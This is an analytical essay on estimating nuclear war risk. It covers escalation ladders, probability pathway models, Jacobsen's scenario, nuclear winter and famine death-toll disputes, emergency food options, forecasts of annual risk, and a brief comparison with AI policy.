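| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A demonstration strike on the enemy's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on missile silos |
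| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Attacks on cities, ending in "spasm" war |

Nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15 of Kahn's escalation ladder, and Kahn thought both sides might treat the explosion as an accident. Prospect magazine cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's count of almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that. Kahn wanted to challenge the idea that using one nuclear weapon would lead straight to using them all. Planners could use the ladder to look for points where leaders might stop or de-escalate, and ask what forces and messages they would need at each one. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts, quotes Kahn's view that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war and that none of them is inevitable.

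Scenarios may have changed some minds. Kahn used to ask audiences how the president would respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York City. By 1965 the overwhelming majority suggested calling Moscow. Kahn believed that five years earlier most audiences would have chosen a massive counterattack without any further communication, and he credited the change to serious and fictional discussions of nuclear war. But by then the Cuban missile crisis had happened and Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline, so scenarios were probably not the only cause.

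The ladder is much less reliable as a guide to how a nuclear war would go. It depends on each side understanding what the other's moves mean, and the historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that the Cold War record makes this very doubtful. Kahn recognised part of the problem and drew a different ladder for the Soviet Union. Kevin Tebbit, formerly the top civil servant at the British defence ministry, pointed out that Britain and France never had the forces to go through all those phases. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises Kahn and similar writers for relying on rational choice, since people might not act rationally after the first nuclear explosion. The lower rungs resemble real crises over Berlin and Cuba, but nobody has experienced the upper ones.

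Kahn also thought nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident. His escalation ladder is therefore little help with false alarms, which could lead a government to order a massive launch without any earlier escalation.

### Splitting a war into steps

Later researchers have tried to add the probabilities that Kahn left out. They usually use a pathway model, which divides a war into linked steps and estimates the probability of each. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) describe 14 scenarios that they hope cover every important way a nuclear war could begin.

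In six of these scenarios, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack but decides to strike first. These begin with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, each of which can escalate either deliberately or against everyone's wishes. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons, and launches what it thinks is retaliation. Four of the eight begin with a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The rest begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket launch, a human error or a technical fault.

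The overall formula is:

annual rate of nuclear war = (threats per year × probability that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × probability that a false belief leads to a launch)

The steps within a scenario multiply because all of them have to happen. Separate scenarios add up because any one of them is enough.

A single false-alarm chain shows how the multiplication works. All the inputs here are invented:

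- 0.5 serious false alarms a year
- a 0.02 probability that a false alarm falls in a crisis
- a 0.1 probability that leaders then believe it
- a 0.2 probability that they respond by launching

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000

Tripling every input raises the result 81 times, to about 1 in 62 a year, while cutting each to a third lowers it to 1 in 405,000. Estimates of things that have rarely or never happened can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so reasonable-looking guesses can make the danger seem either urgent or negligible.

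The steps also affect one another. Baum and colleagues point out that tense periods bring more military exercises, which can cause more false alarms, and that leaders are more likely to believe false alarms during these periods. Suppose the two countries spend 2 per cent of their time in crisis. An analyst who used 0.02 as the second input would be assuming that alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times, and the result would probably be too low.

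Some of the inputs come from historical incidents. Baum and colleagues collected 60, which give some idea of how often such incidents occur, but not how often they would lead to war. Even a single case can be hard to interpret. During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer refused to allow a launch, but by others, the submarine never came close to firing. The collection also overrepresents the United States, which is relatively open about its mistakes. Baum and colleagues didn't give an overall probability because they decided it would involve too much guesswork.

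In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the likelihood of one kind of nuclear war, in which Russia or the United States launches because of a false alarm. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, using ranges for the uncertain inputs. The middle 90 per cent of their results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07 a year, a 350-fold range.

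Part of the difficulty is how to treat a step that has never happened. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times the step could have happened and didn't. After n such occasions, the average estimate is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which a false warning had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in Russia in 1995. From that one case, which ended without a launch, their method gives an average probability of 1 in 3 that a leader in that position would launch. That seems far too high for a president's willingness to start a nuclear war, and it reflects how little anyone knows more than how presidents would act. Barrett and colleagues say the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious at this step.

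Their comparisons between precautions are more useful, because an error in a shared input, such as the rate of false alarms, affects the estimates with and without a precaution and so partly cancels out. The median estimate fell by about two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders longer to check a warning. It fell by about half if both kept their forces off high alert half the time, but this is weaker evidence for the precaution than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues assumed that a force on lowered alert would not respond to a false alarm. They also warn that a country could exploit the submarine arrangement by moving its submarines back in for a surprise attack.

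A chain can help even if nobody trusts the numbers. In the invented example, governments could lower the risk by reducing false alarms, avoiding crises, making officers more sceptical of warnings or giving leaders a reason to wait.

### The single vivid story

Annie Jacobsen's bestseller *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) follows one sequence of events in great detail. Without warning, North Korea fires a missile at Washington and another at a nuclear power station in California. American interceptors fail to stop them. The president orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads, and the missiles have to fly over Russia. Faulty Russian satellites overcount the missiles, Washington can't get through to Moscow, and Russia launches at the United States and Europe. The missile exchange ends 72 minutes after the first launch, and about five billion people eventually die.

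Jacobsen interviewed dozens of specialists, and many reviewers praised the research. The Arms Control Association thought that the book drew useful attention to the president's sole authority to launch and to the danger of launch on warning. Reviewers disagreed more about the plot:

- NuclearBan.US, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, found the opening surprising because such an attack would be suicidal for North Korea, while errors and accidents have repeatedly brought the world close to war.
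- A review published by Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, defended the choice, citing North Korea's long-range missiles and erratic behaviour.
- Global Security Review, which is hostile to the book's case for disarmament, objected that Russia enters the war only through "unlikely errors".
- Freedman questioned whether Washington would really be unable to reach Moscow.
- Peter Huessy, an American deterrence specialist, asked why the president would send land-based missiles over Russia when submarines could fire from somewhere else.

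After the North Korean attack, the scenario includes five more steps: the interceptors miss, the president sends missiles over Russia, Moscow can't be reached, the satellites overcount the missiles, and Russia launches. If the attack happens and each step is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 1 in 32. Each extra uncertain detail lowers that chance further.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion and a break together can't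 be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplies a reason for the break and makes it easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A minute-by-minute account of a nuclear war can mislead readers in the same way, even if the writer has researched the weapons well.

Still, the low probability of Jacobsen's plot doesn't make nuclear war unlikely, because a war could start in many other ways. In *A Horrifying and Believable Path to Nuclear War with North Korea*, North Korean air defences mistake a South Korean airliner for an American bomber and shoot it down. South Korea launches a limited missile strike in response, without telling Washington. Kim Jong Un thinks the strike is the start of an American plot to kill him and orders a nuclear attack. This exact sequence is also unlikely, but unlike Jacobsen's plot, it doesn't require anyone to start a war for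 no apparent reason.

The two stories suggest different precautions, so someone who has read only one of them might fix the wrong problem. Jacobsen's story supports having a reliable line to Moscow and retaliatory missile routes that avoid Russia, while the airliner story supports closer consultation between allies.

### Nuclear war as a comparison for AI

People who worry about AI use nuclear war as a measure of how bad things could get and as a model for what to do about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

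The statement is about priorities. It doesn't claim that AI and nuclear war are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so people with very different views of the threat could sign it. Nuclear war is also an imprecise benchmark, because experts disagree about both how likely it is and how many people it would kill.

In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington for a roundtable that covered, among other subjects, the use of nuclear history as a model for AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the event, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the comparison informative but incomplete. Both technologies have attracted huge investment and raised fears of an arms race, and both have civilian and military uses. But governments developed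 nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies lead AI research. The effects of nuclear weapons are also comparatively well understood, while the risks from AI are uncertain and keep changing.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote a paper for the roundtable's participants that discusses the differences between nuclear weapons and AI in more detail. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can define a significant amount and account for the material. Panda argues that it is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. He raises this as an objection to the proposal, sometimes made, to control AI through computing power in the same way. AI may also never have a moment like Hiroshima, after which everyone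 knew that the bomb existed. AI could spread gradually, as electricity did, or a breakthrough could go unrecognised for a while. The participants doubted that governments could simply copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI.

Panda thinks the history of nuclear organisations is more useful. In Panda's view, misperception, poor communication and bad incentives did more than the bomb to make the Cuban missile crisis dangerous. AI developers would therefore need a good safety culture as well as well-designed systems, much as Sagan argued for nuclear forces. But Panda warns that experts still disagree about what the nuclear age teaches. Someone who thinks deterrence kept the peace and someone who thinks the world was lucky could draw opposite lessons for AI.

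## How many people a nuclear war would kill

Estimates of the death toll from a nuclear war run from tens of millions to most of humanity. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the question since the 1980s, says explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, fallout about a tenth as many, and famine perhaps ten times as many as the explosions. These rough figures come from the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026).

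The famous figure of five billion deaths, which also appears in Jacobsen's book, is therefore mostly an estimate of deaths from famine. It depends on nuclear winter, the global cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, traces the steps from warheads to famine, some of which are much better understood than others.

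| Step | How well known |
|---|---|
| Number, yield and targets of the weapons | A guess about decisions in wartime |
| Blast and burns | Well measured, from tests and two bombed cities |
| Fallout | Well measured, but depends on wind and height of burst |
| Fire spread and soot production | Poorly measured for modern cities |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere | Disputed |
| Lost sunlight and cooling from a given amount of soot | Fairly well modelled |
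| Crop losses | Modelled, but barely tested in cold, dim conditions |
| Trade and food response | A guess about governments |

The number of deaths depends on all of these, so its uncertainty is larger than that of any single step.

### Explosions and fallout

The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. It assumed that a country would fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve. The targets matter as much as the number of detonations, because a city has much more to burn than the open country around a missile silo.

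Immediate deaths are relatively easy to calculate for a given set of targets. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Most strategic weapons today exceed 100 kilotons. One such weapon could devastate buildings several kilometres away, according to *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a report from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 100-kiloton weapon, with nearly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, flattens only about 3.5 times the area.

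Fallout is radioactive debris that comes back down after a nuclear explosion. The most dangerous fallout comes from weapons that explode at or near the ground and suck up soil and rubble, and it lands within about a day. With the same weapons, an attack on missile silos would probably cause more fallout but less soot than an attack on cities.

Fallout seems to be a much smaller danger far from the war. In a 2026 study from the University of Exeter, Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions on the border between Russia and Ukraine. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports that about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material landed in the Southern Hemisphere and calls this a serious global problem. But according to Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, the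 highest total dose in distant countries was 0.9 millisieverts, well below natural background radiation, and dangerous exposure occurred only in the war zone during the first 48 hours.

### Where five billion comes from

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the five-billion figure in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They started with six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, and used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. From these changes, a crop model estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that harvests of all other crops would shrink by the average for these four. They used another model for ocean fishing and estimated how many animals the remaining grass and grain could feed. Then they added up each country's calories for the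 second year after the war, by which time they assumed stored food would be gone.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by explosions | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
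| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. In that war, farmland cools by as much as 14.8 °C. For comparison, the whole planet was on average about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. Calories from the four main crops fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

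To calculate the last column, Xia and colleagues assumed that each country would give 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it could feed and nothing to everyone else. They used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, and about four in five of those people would starve after the largest war.

They also assumed that all international food trade would stop, and that people would eat half the grain normally fed to animals. The trade assumption strongly affects the results for the smaller wars. In the same calculations, ending trade in 2010 with no war and normal harvests left about 5 per cent of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people eat some of the animals' grain. So the 255 million deaths can't be attributed to soot alone.

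A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. The same harvest could feed everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted nothing and people ate all the grain meant for animals. In the largest war, the shortage would be too severe for these measures to feed everyone. Even if people ate everything that households now throw away, the toll would fall only to 5.1 billion.

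The assumed wars are also large. The biggest India–Pakistan case uses 500 weapons, but SIPRI estimates that the two countries have 360 between them. The US–Russian case uses 4,400 weapons, all of which hit urban areas. That is more than twice as many weapons as in the National Academies' largest scenario, and more than the roughly 3,570 that the two countries keep on missiles or at bases with operational forces. A war with fewer weapons, some of them aimed at silos, would probably make much less soot.

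Other omissions make the estimates too low. Xia and colleagues left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and damage from ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere and helps destroy the ozone that blocks this light. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), earlier simulations with 150 million tonnes of soot gave an ultraviolet index above 35 in the tropics six to ten years after the war. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

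### The dispute over soot

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, where it doesn't rain, can stay for years. Whether a nuclear war causes a global famine can therefore depend on how high the soot rises.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, challenged the earlier estimates. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the smallest India–Pakistan war, including the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rising smoke. They got about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres. The cooling was small, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

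They also simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper troposphere, at about 9 to 13 kilometres, and found about as much global cooling as earlier studies had. The two sides therefore largely agree on how soot would affect the climate once it was high enough, but disagree on whether it would rise that far.

Alan Robock, a Rutgers climate scientist and one of Xia's co-authors, raised four objections with colleagues. The Los Alamos group answered them in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019):

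- Robock's group said the simulated district held too little fuel. The Los Alamos group ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads.
- Robock's group said the wind was too strong for a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inward, sending up a powerful column of smoke. The Los Alamos group answered that its wind of 2.4 metres per second was below the limit for one.
- The simulations left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in rising smoke, which would push the smoke higher. The Los Alamos group agreed that this needed more research.
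- The fire simulations covered only 40 minutes. The Los Alamos group said that this is when fires emit most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere.

Reisner and colleagues conceded that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one is unlikely in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. This argument is reasonable, and they had erred towards too much soot by assuming that all the fuel would turn into it. But the argument applies less well to places with many wooden houses, such as American suburbs. Their result is also for 100 small weapons, so it isn't a direct test of the five-billion figure, which comes from a war with 4,400 larger ones.

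Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on the fires (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*). When 10 kilograms of material burned per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the world didn't cool. When 16 times as much burned and there were 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

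Fuel matters so much because it affects both how much soot a fire makes and how high the soot goes:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose 100 fires burn 13 square kilometres each and 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the fires make about 4.2 million tonnes of soot. If 80 per cent of it reaches the stratosphere, that is 3.3 million tonnes. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, they make 260,000 tonnes, and if only 5 per cent reaches the stratosphere, that is 13,000 tonnes. These percentages are invented, but they show how a 16-fold difference in fuel can become a 256-fold difference in the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

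Weather adds more uncertainty. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that humid air can help smoke rise by forming clouds, and that wind speed helps determine whether a firestorm forms. But clouds also produce rain, which washes soot out, so including moisture in the models could support either side.

Scientists also disagree about how long the soot would stay. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated that the amount of soot in the stratosphere would fall to about 37 per cent of its previous level every 8.7 years. Earlier studies had estimated that the same drop would take 4 to 6.5 years. After five years, 56 per cent of the soot would remain at the slowest of these rates and 29 per cent at the fastest. In the Livermore simulations, the soot's effect on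 sunlight lasted only about four years.

Recent wildfires support part of the nuclear winter theory. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 and Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires supplied at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in Xia's table, and we can't infer from them how much of a burning city's soot would rise in this way.

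Many newer studies don't test the disputed step either. The Exeter researchers found that a war on the Russia–Ukraine border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by an average of about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. But they took their soot figure, 5 million tonnes, from the India–Pakistan studies and didn't work out how much fuel Eastern European cities contain.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe climate effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross suspects that institutional interests are part of the reason for the split, because a nuclear winter that also starved the attacker would weaken the case for a first-strike capability. This possible bias is a good reason to want open data from the laboratories, but it doesn't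 show that their physics is wrong. Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, also found substantial cooling, which fits the pattern badly.

### The National Academies and the UN panel

The National Academies' June 2025 report, which Congress requested, gives no death toll. The committee reviewed existing research, ran no models of its own, and did not link its four war scenarios to outcomes. The committee judged that missing data and untested models ruled out precise estimates, and that the uncertainty grows with each step from explosion to famine.

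The National Academies committee had fairly high confidence in climate models. It was much less sure about how cities burn, what their smoke contains, and how people would choose targets and later distribute food. It also thought that many older studies assumed far more warheads than today's arsenals would allow.

The committee's instructions excluded fallout, so its report isn't a full account of the harm, especially for an attack on missile silos. The report recommends that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, coordinate the mapping of urban fuel. The agency has the resources, but given the distrust that Ross describes, outsiders would probably accept the results only if they could check the data.

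The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in December 2024. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel has 21 experts and will cover radiation as well as climate, farming, health and the economy. It has taken outside submissions and is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. The last UN study of the subject dates from 1988. Participants at the Pugwash workshop said that Nordic countries had abstained on related UN resolutions, reportedly because they feared critics would use the findings against NATO's nuclear deterrent.

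### Whether emergency food could prevent the famine

Xia and colleagues assumed little change in how people produce food. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to the UN panel, summarises research on what might happen if people adapted quickly. Much of that research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that develops plans for adapting food production and contributed to the submission.

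The options include moving hardy crops to places that are still warm enough, building greenhouses, farming seaweed and growing edible microbes in industrial tanks. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, which found that fast adaptation and continued trade could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths, given large-scale cooperation and food aid. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) examined whether these foods could provide a balanced diet after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. According to Jehn's summary, they could prevent serious deficiencies, but poor countries might not get enough of them without trade and aid.

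This work shows that famine on the scale Xia estimates is not physically inevitable, but it doesn't show that relief efforts would be likely to succeed. Most of the evidence comes from models. Factories would also have to expand after a war had disrupted power, transport and finance. Jehn cites an estimate that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the losses from cold. The world stores roughly nine months of food, which leaves little time to respond. Governments may also hoard food, as several did on a much smaller scale by restricting rice exports in 2007 and 2008. Jehn considers trade and cooperation the main bottleneck, and researchers have barely studied how to maintain either after a nuclear war.

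### Mass casualties, collapse and extinction

People often use "catastrophe" for three different outcomes. The first is mass casualties, meaning millions of deaths or more. The evidence that a nuclear war could cause this is strong, because explosions over cities would be enough. Even if the Los Alamos group is right about soot, 100 small weapons could kill about 27 million people.

Collapse of civilisation would mean that governments, trade and industry stopped working across most of the world and didn't recover for generations. A large war could plausibly cause this, but nobody has a tested model of it. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a 2026 white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, warns that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance that overwhelm governments. Jehn cites a new study in which deeper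 frost disrupts drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Such research shows how failures could spread, but gives little idea of when they would add up to a collapse or how quickly people could make repairs.

The evidence that a nuclear war would cause human extinction is much weaker. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. Even in Xia's worst case, about 1.4 billion people have food at the end of the second year. Australia does better than most countries because cooler weather does little harm to its wheat. Toon compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, after which about 75 per cent of known species died out, but says the impact was more extreme. Most climate simulations of nuclear war stop after 15 to 20 years, so they can't exclude slower damage, but their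 results don't suggest that everyone would die.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the amount of burnable material in the cities that planners would probably target. Toon suggests using satellites to measure the type and volume of buildings. Surveyors could then check sample buildings to see how much of each would burn. If typical districts in Indian and Pakistani cities held about 10 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, the Los Alamos conclusion would probably be right for a small war there, but it would be hard to defend if they held closer to 160.

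Scientists also need to measure smoke from burning buildings, which Toon says nobody has done. They could burn sample structures and record how much soot each tonne of material produces, what else the smoke contains and how readily the particles absorb water. Those properties affect how much soot is washed out by rain and how strongly sunlight heats the rest.

The rival groups could then simulate the same fires with the same fuel, wind and humidity, run the models for several days, and publish their code. Robock's group has complained that the Los Alamos data and code are not readily available for others to check. Before simulating city fires, the groups could test their models against aircraft measurements of wildfire smoke. If a model got the height of those plumes badly wrong, its results for cities would deserve little trust.

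For the later steps, the National Academies recommend simulating the same war scenarios with different climate models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. No crop model has been calibrated for the light of a nuclear winter, so crops need testing too. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have begun growing plants in chambers that imitate this light.

With these measurements, researchers could determine whether a given attack would cause a nuclear winter, but they still couldn't predict which cities leaders would attack or whether governments would share food afterwards. As of October 2026, no US federal agency had set up a research programme on the subject, according to Toon's lecture announcement.

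## How likely a nuclear war is

Nuclear-armed states have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, so nobody can estimate the risk of such a war by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Beres, in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, concludes that science can predict nothing about such a war, since a probability has to come from how often similar events have happened. But people also use probabilities to express how confident they are about one-off events, such as an election result, and governments need such an estimate to decide how much to spend on prevention. They can base it on the record since 1945 and the judgement of experts and skilled forecasters.

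### What 81 years without a war can prove

The simplest way to turn the record into a probability is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the same one that Barrett and colleagues applied to false alarms. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its chance on the next trial is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no nuclear war in the 81 years since August 1945, that is 1 in 83, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

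This figure depends partly on what is assumed before any evidence is counted. If every probability is treated as equally likely at the start, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year, which hardly anyone would have believed, even in 1945. A common alternative puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1. With the same evidence, it gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or about 0.6 per cent, which is half the earlier estimate.

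Another approach is to ask which annual risks would make the record surprising. If the annual risk were p, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be (1 − p)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so the record alone rules out annual risks above 3.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but it sets no lower limit. Forecasters often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years and gives 3.7 per cent here.

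The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people forecast the risk of catastrophes, including nuclear weapons killing more than 10 per cent of humanity. Most of those who discussed the past rate put it at zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far below that threshold. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded those because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more. Under Laplace's rule, counting 1945 as one event in 82 years doubles the estimated annual risk to 2.4 per cent.

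### Quiet years and crisis years

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and independent of what happened in other years, but the years since 1945 have been very different. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so a war between two nuclear-armed states was impossible. Since then seven more countries have joined the first two, and the total number of warheads has risen to tens of thousands and then fallen.

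The danger also seems to be concentrated in crises. Bunn's lecture slides, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), cite President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. They also cite a 2022 estimate by US agencies of a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), relying on the journalist Bob Woodward, gives the same 50 per cent figure but a different trigger, the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson. In both accounts, the figure is the chance of nuclear use if the trigger occurred, not the overall risk in 2022.

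Suppose the risk of nuclear war was one in three in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 80 years. The average would be about 0.5 per cent a year, which is five times too high for a quiet year and 65 times too low for 1962. To estimate this year's risk, we would need to know whether it is a quiet year or a crisis year, and we can't learn that by counting peaceful years.

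Some of the tournament's forecasters spread the risk evenly over time, while others thought the war in Ukraine and tension between the United States and China made the period up to the end of 2024 unusually dangerous. Those who disagreed called this recency bias, the habit of giving too much weight to recent events. The period passed without nuclear use, which is only weak evidence for either side.

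### Histories that nobody survives

A more philosophical objection to learning from the record is that people can only look back on histories that left survivors. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

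If the annual risk of nuclear war were 3 per cent, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 8.5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if the annual risk were 0.1 per cent. On ordinary reasoning, the record therefore favours the lower risk by about 11 to 1. But if a nuclear war would leave no observers, everyone who looks back would see a record without one at either level of risk, and on this argument the record favours neither.

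Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that this makes the record misleading. A well-known reply uses the philosopher John Leslie's example of a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could only have observed survival, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, people are more likely to be alive in 2026 if the world is safe, so being alive is evidence that it is. This reply seems right, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

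The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for disasters that would kill everyone. If a war left one person in five alive, as in Xia's worst case, and we weighted each possible history by the number of people left to look back on it, the record would still favour the safe world by about 3 to 1. For a war that killed 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, this weighting would make almost no difference.

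### What experts and superforecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on world events) and 401 members of the American public. The respondents estimated the probability that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

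| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as an annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.26% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.53% |

The last column spreads the risk evenly over 20 years, using 1 − (1 − P)^(1/20), where P is the 20-year probability.

All three medians are well below the roughly 20 per cent that Laplace's rule implies for the same period. One reason is the high threshold, which a single nuclear strike on a battlefield would not meet. People with low forecasts also cited deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the long record of non-use. Those with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control.

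The superforecasters' record is a reason to favour their forecasts, but most of the evidence for that record comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody can check the forecasts until 2045, so Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the experts' median. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the most accurate third. This casts some doubt on the highest forecasts, but the test is partly circular, because people who think the risk is high probably expect their colleagues to agree.

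The forecasts also fit badly with earlier ones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by 2050. That is about 0.06 per cent a year, slightly more than superforecasters gave two years later for a nuclear war that killed at least 10 million. The later figure should have been higher, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. Different people may have answered, and the tournament took place soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even so, we should not read much into a twofold or threefold difference between such forecasts.

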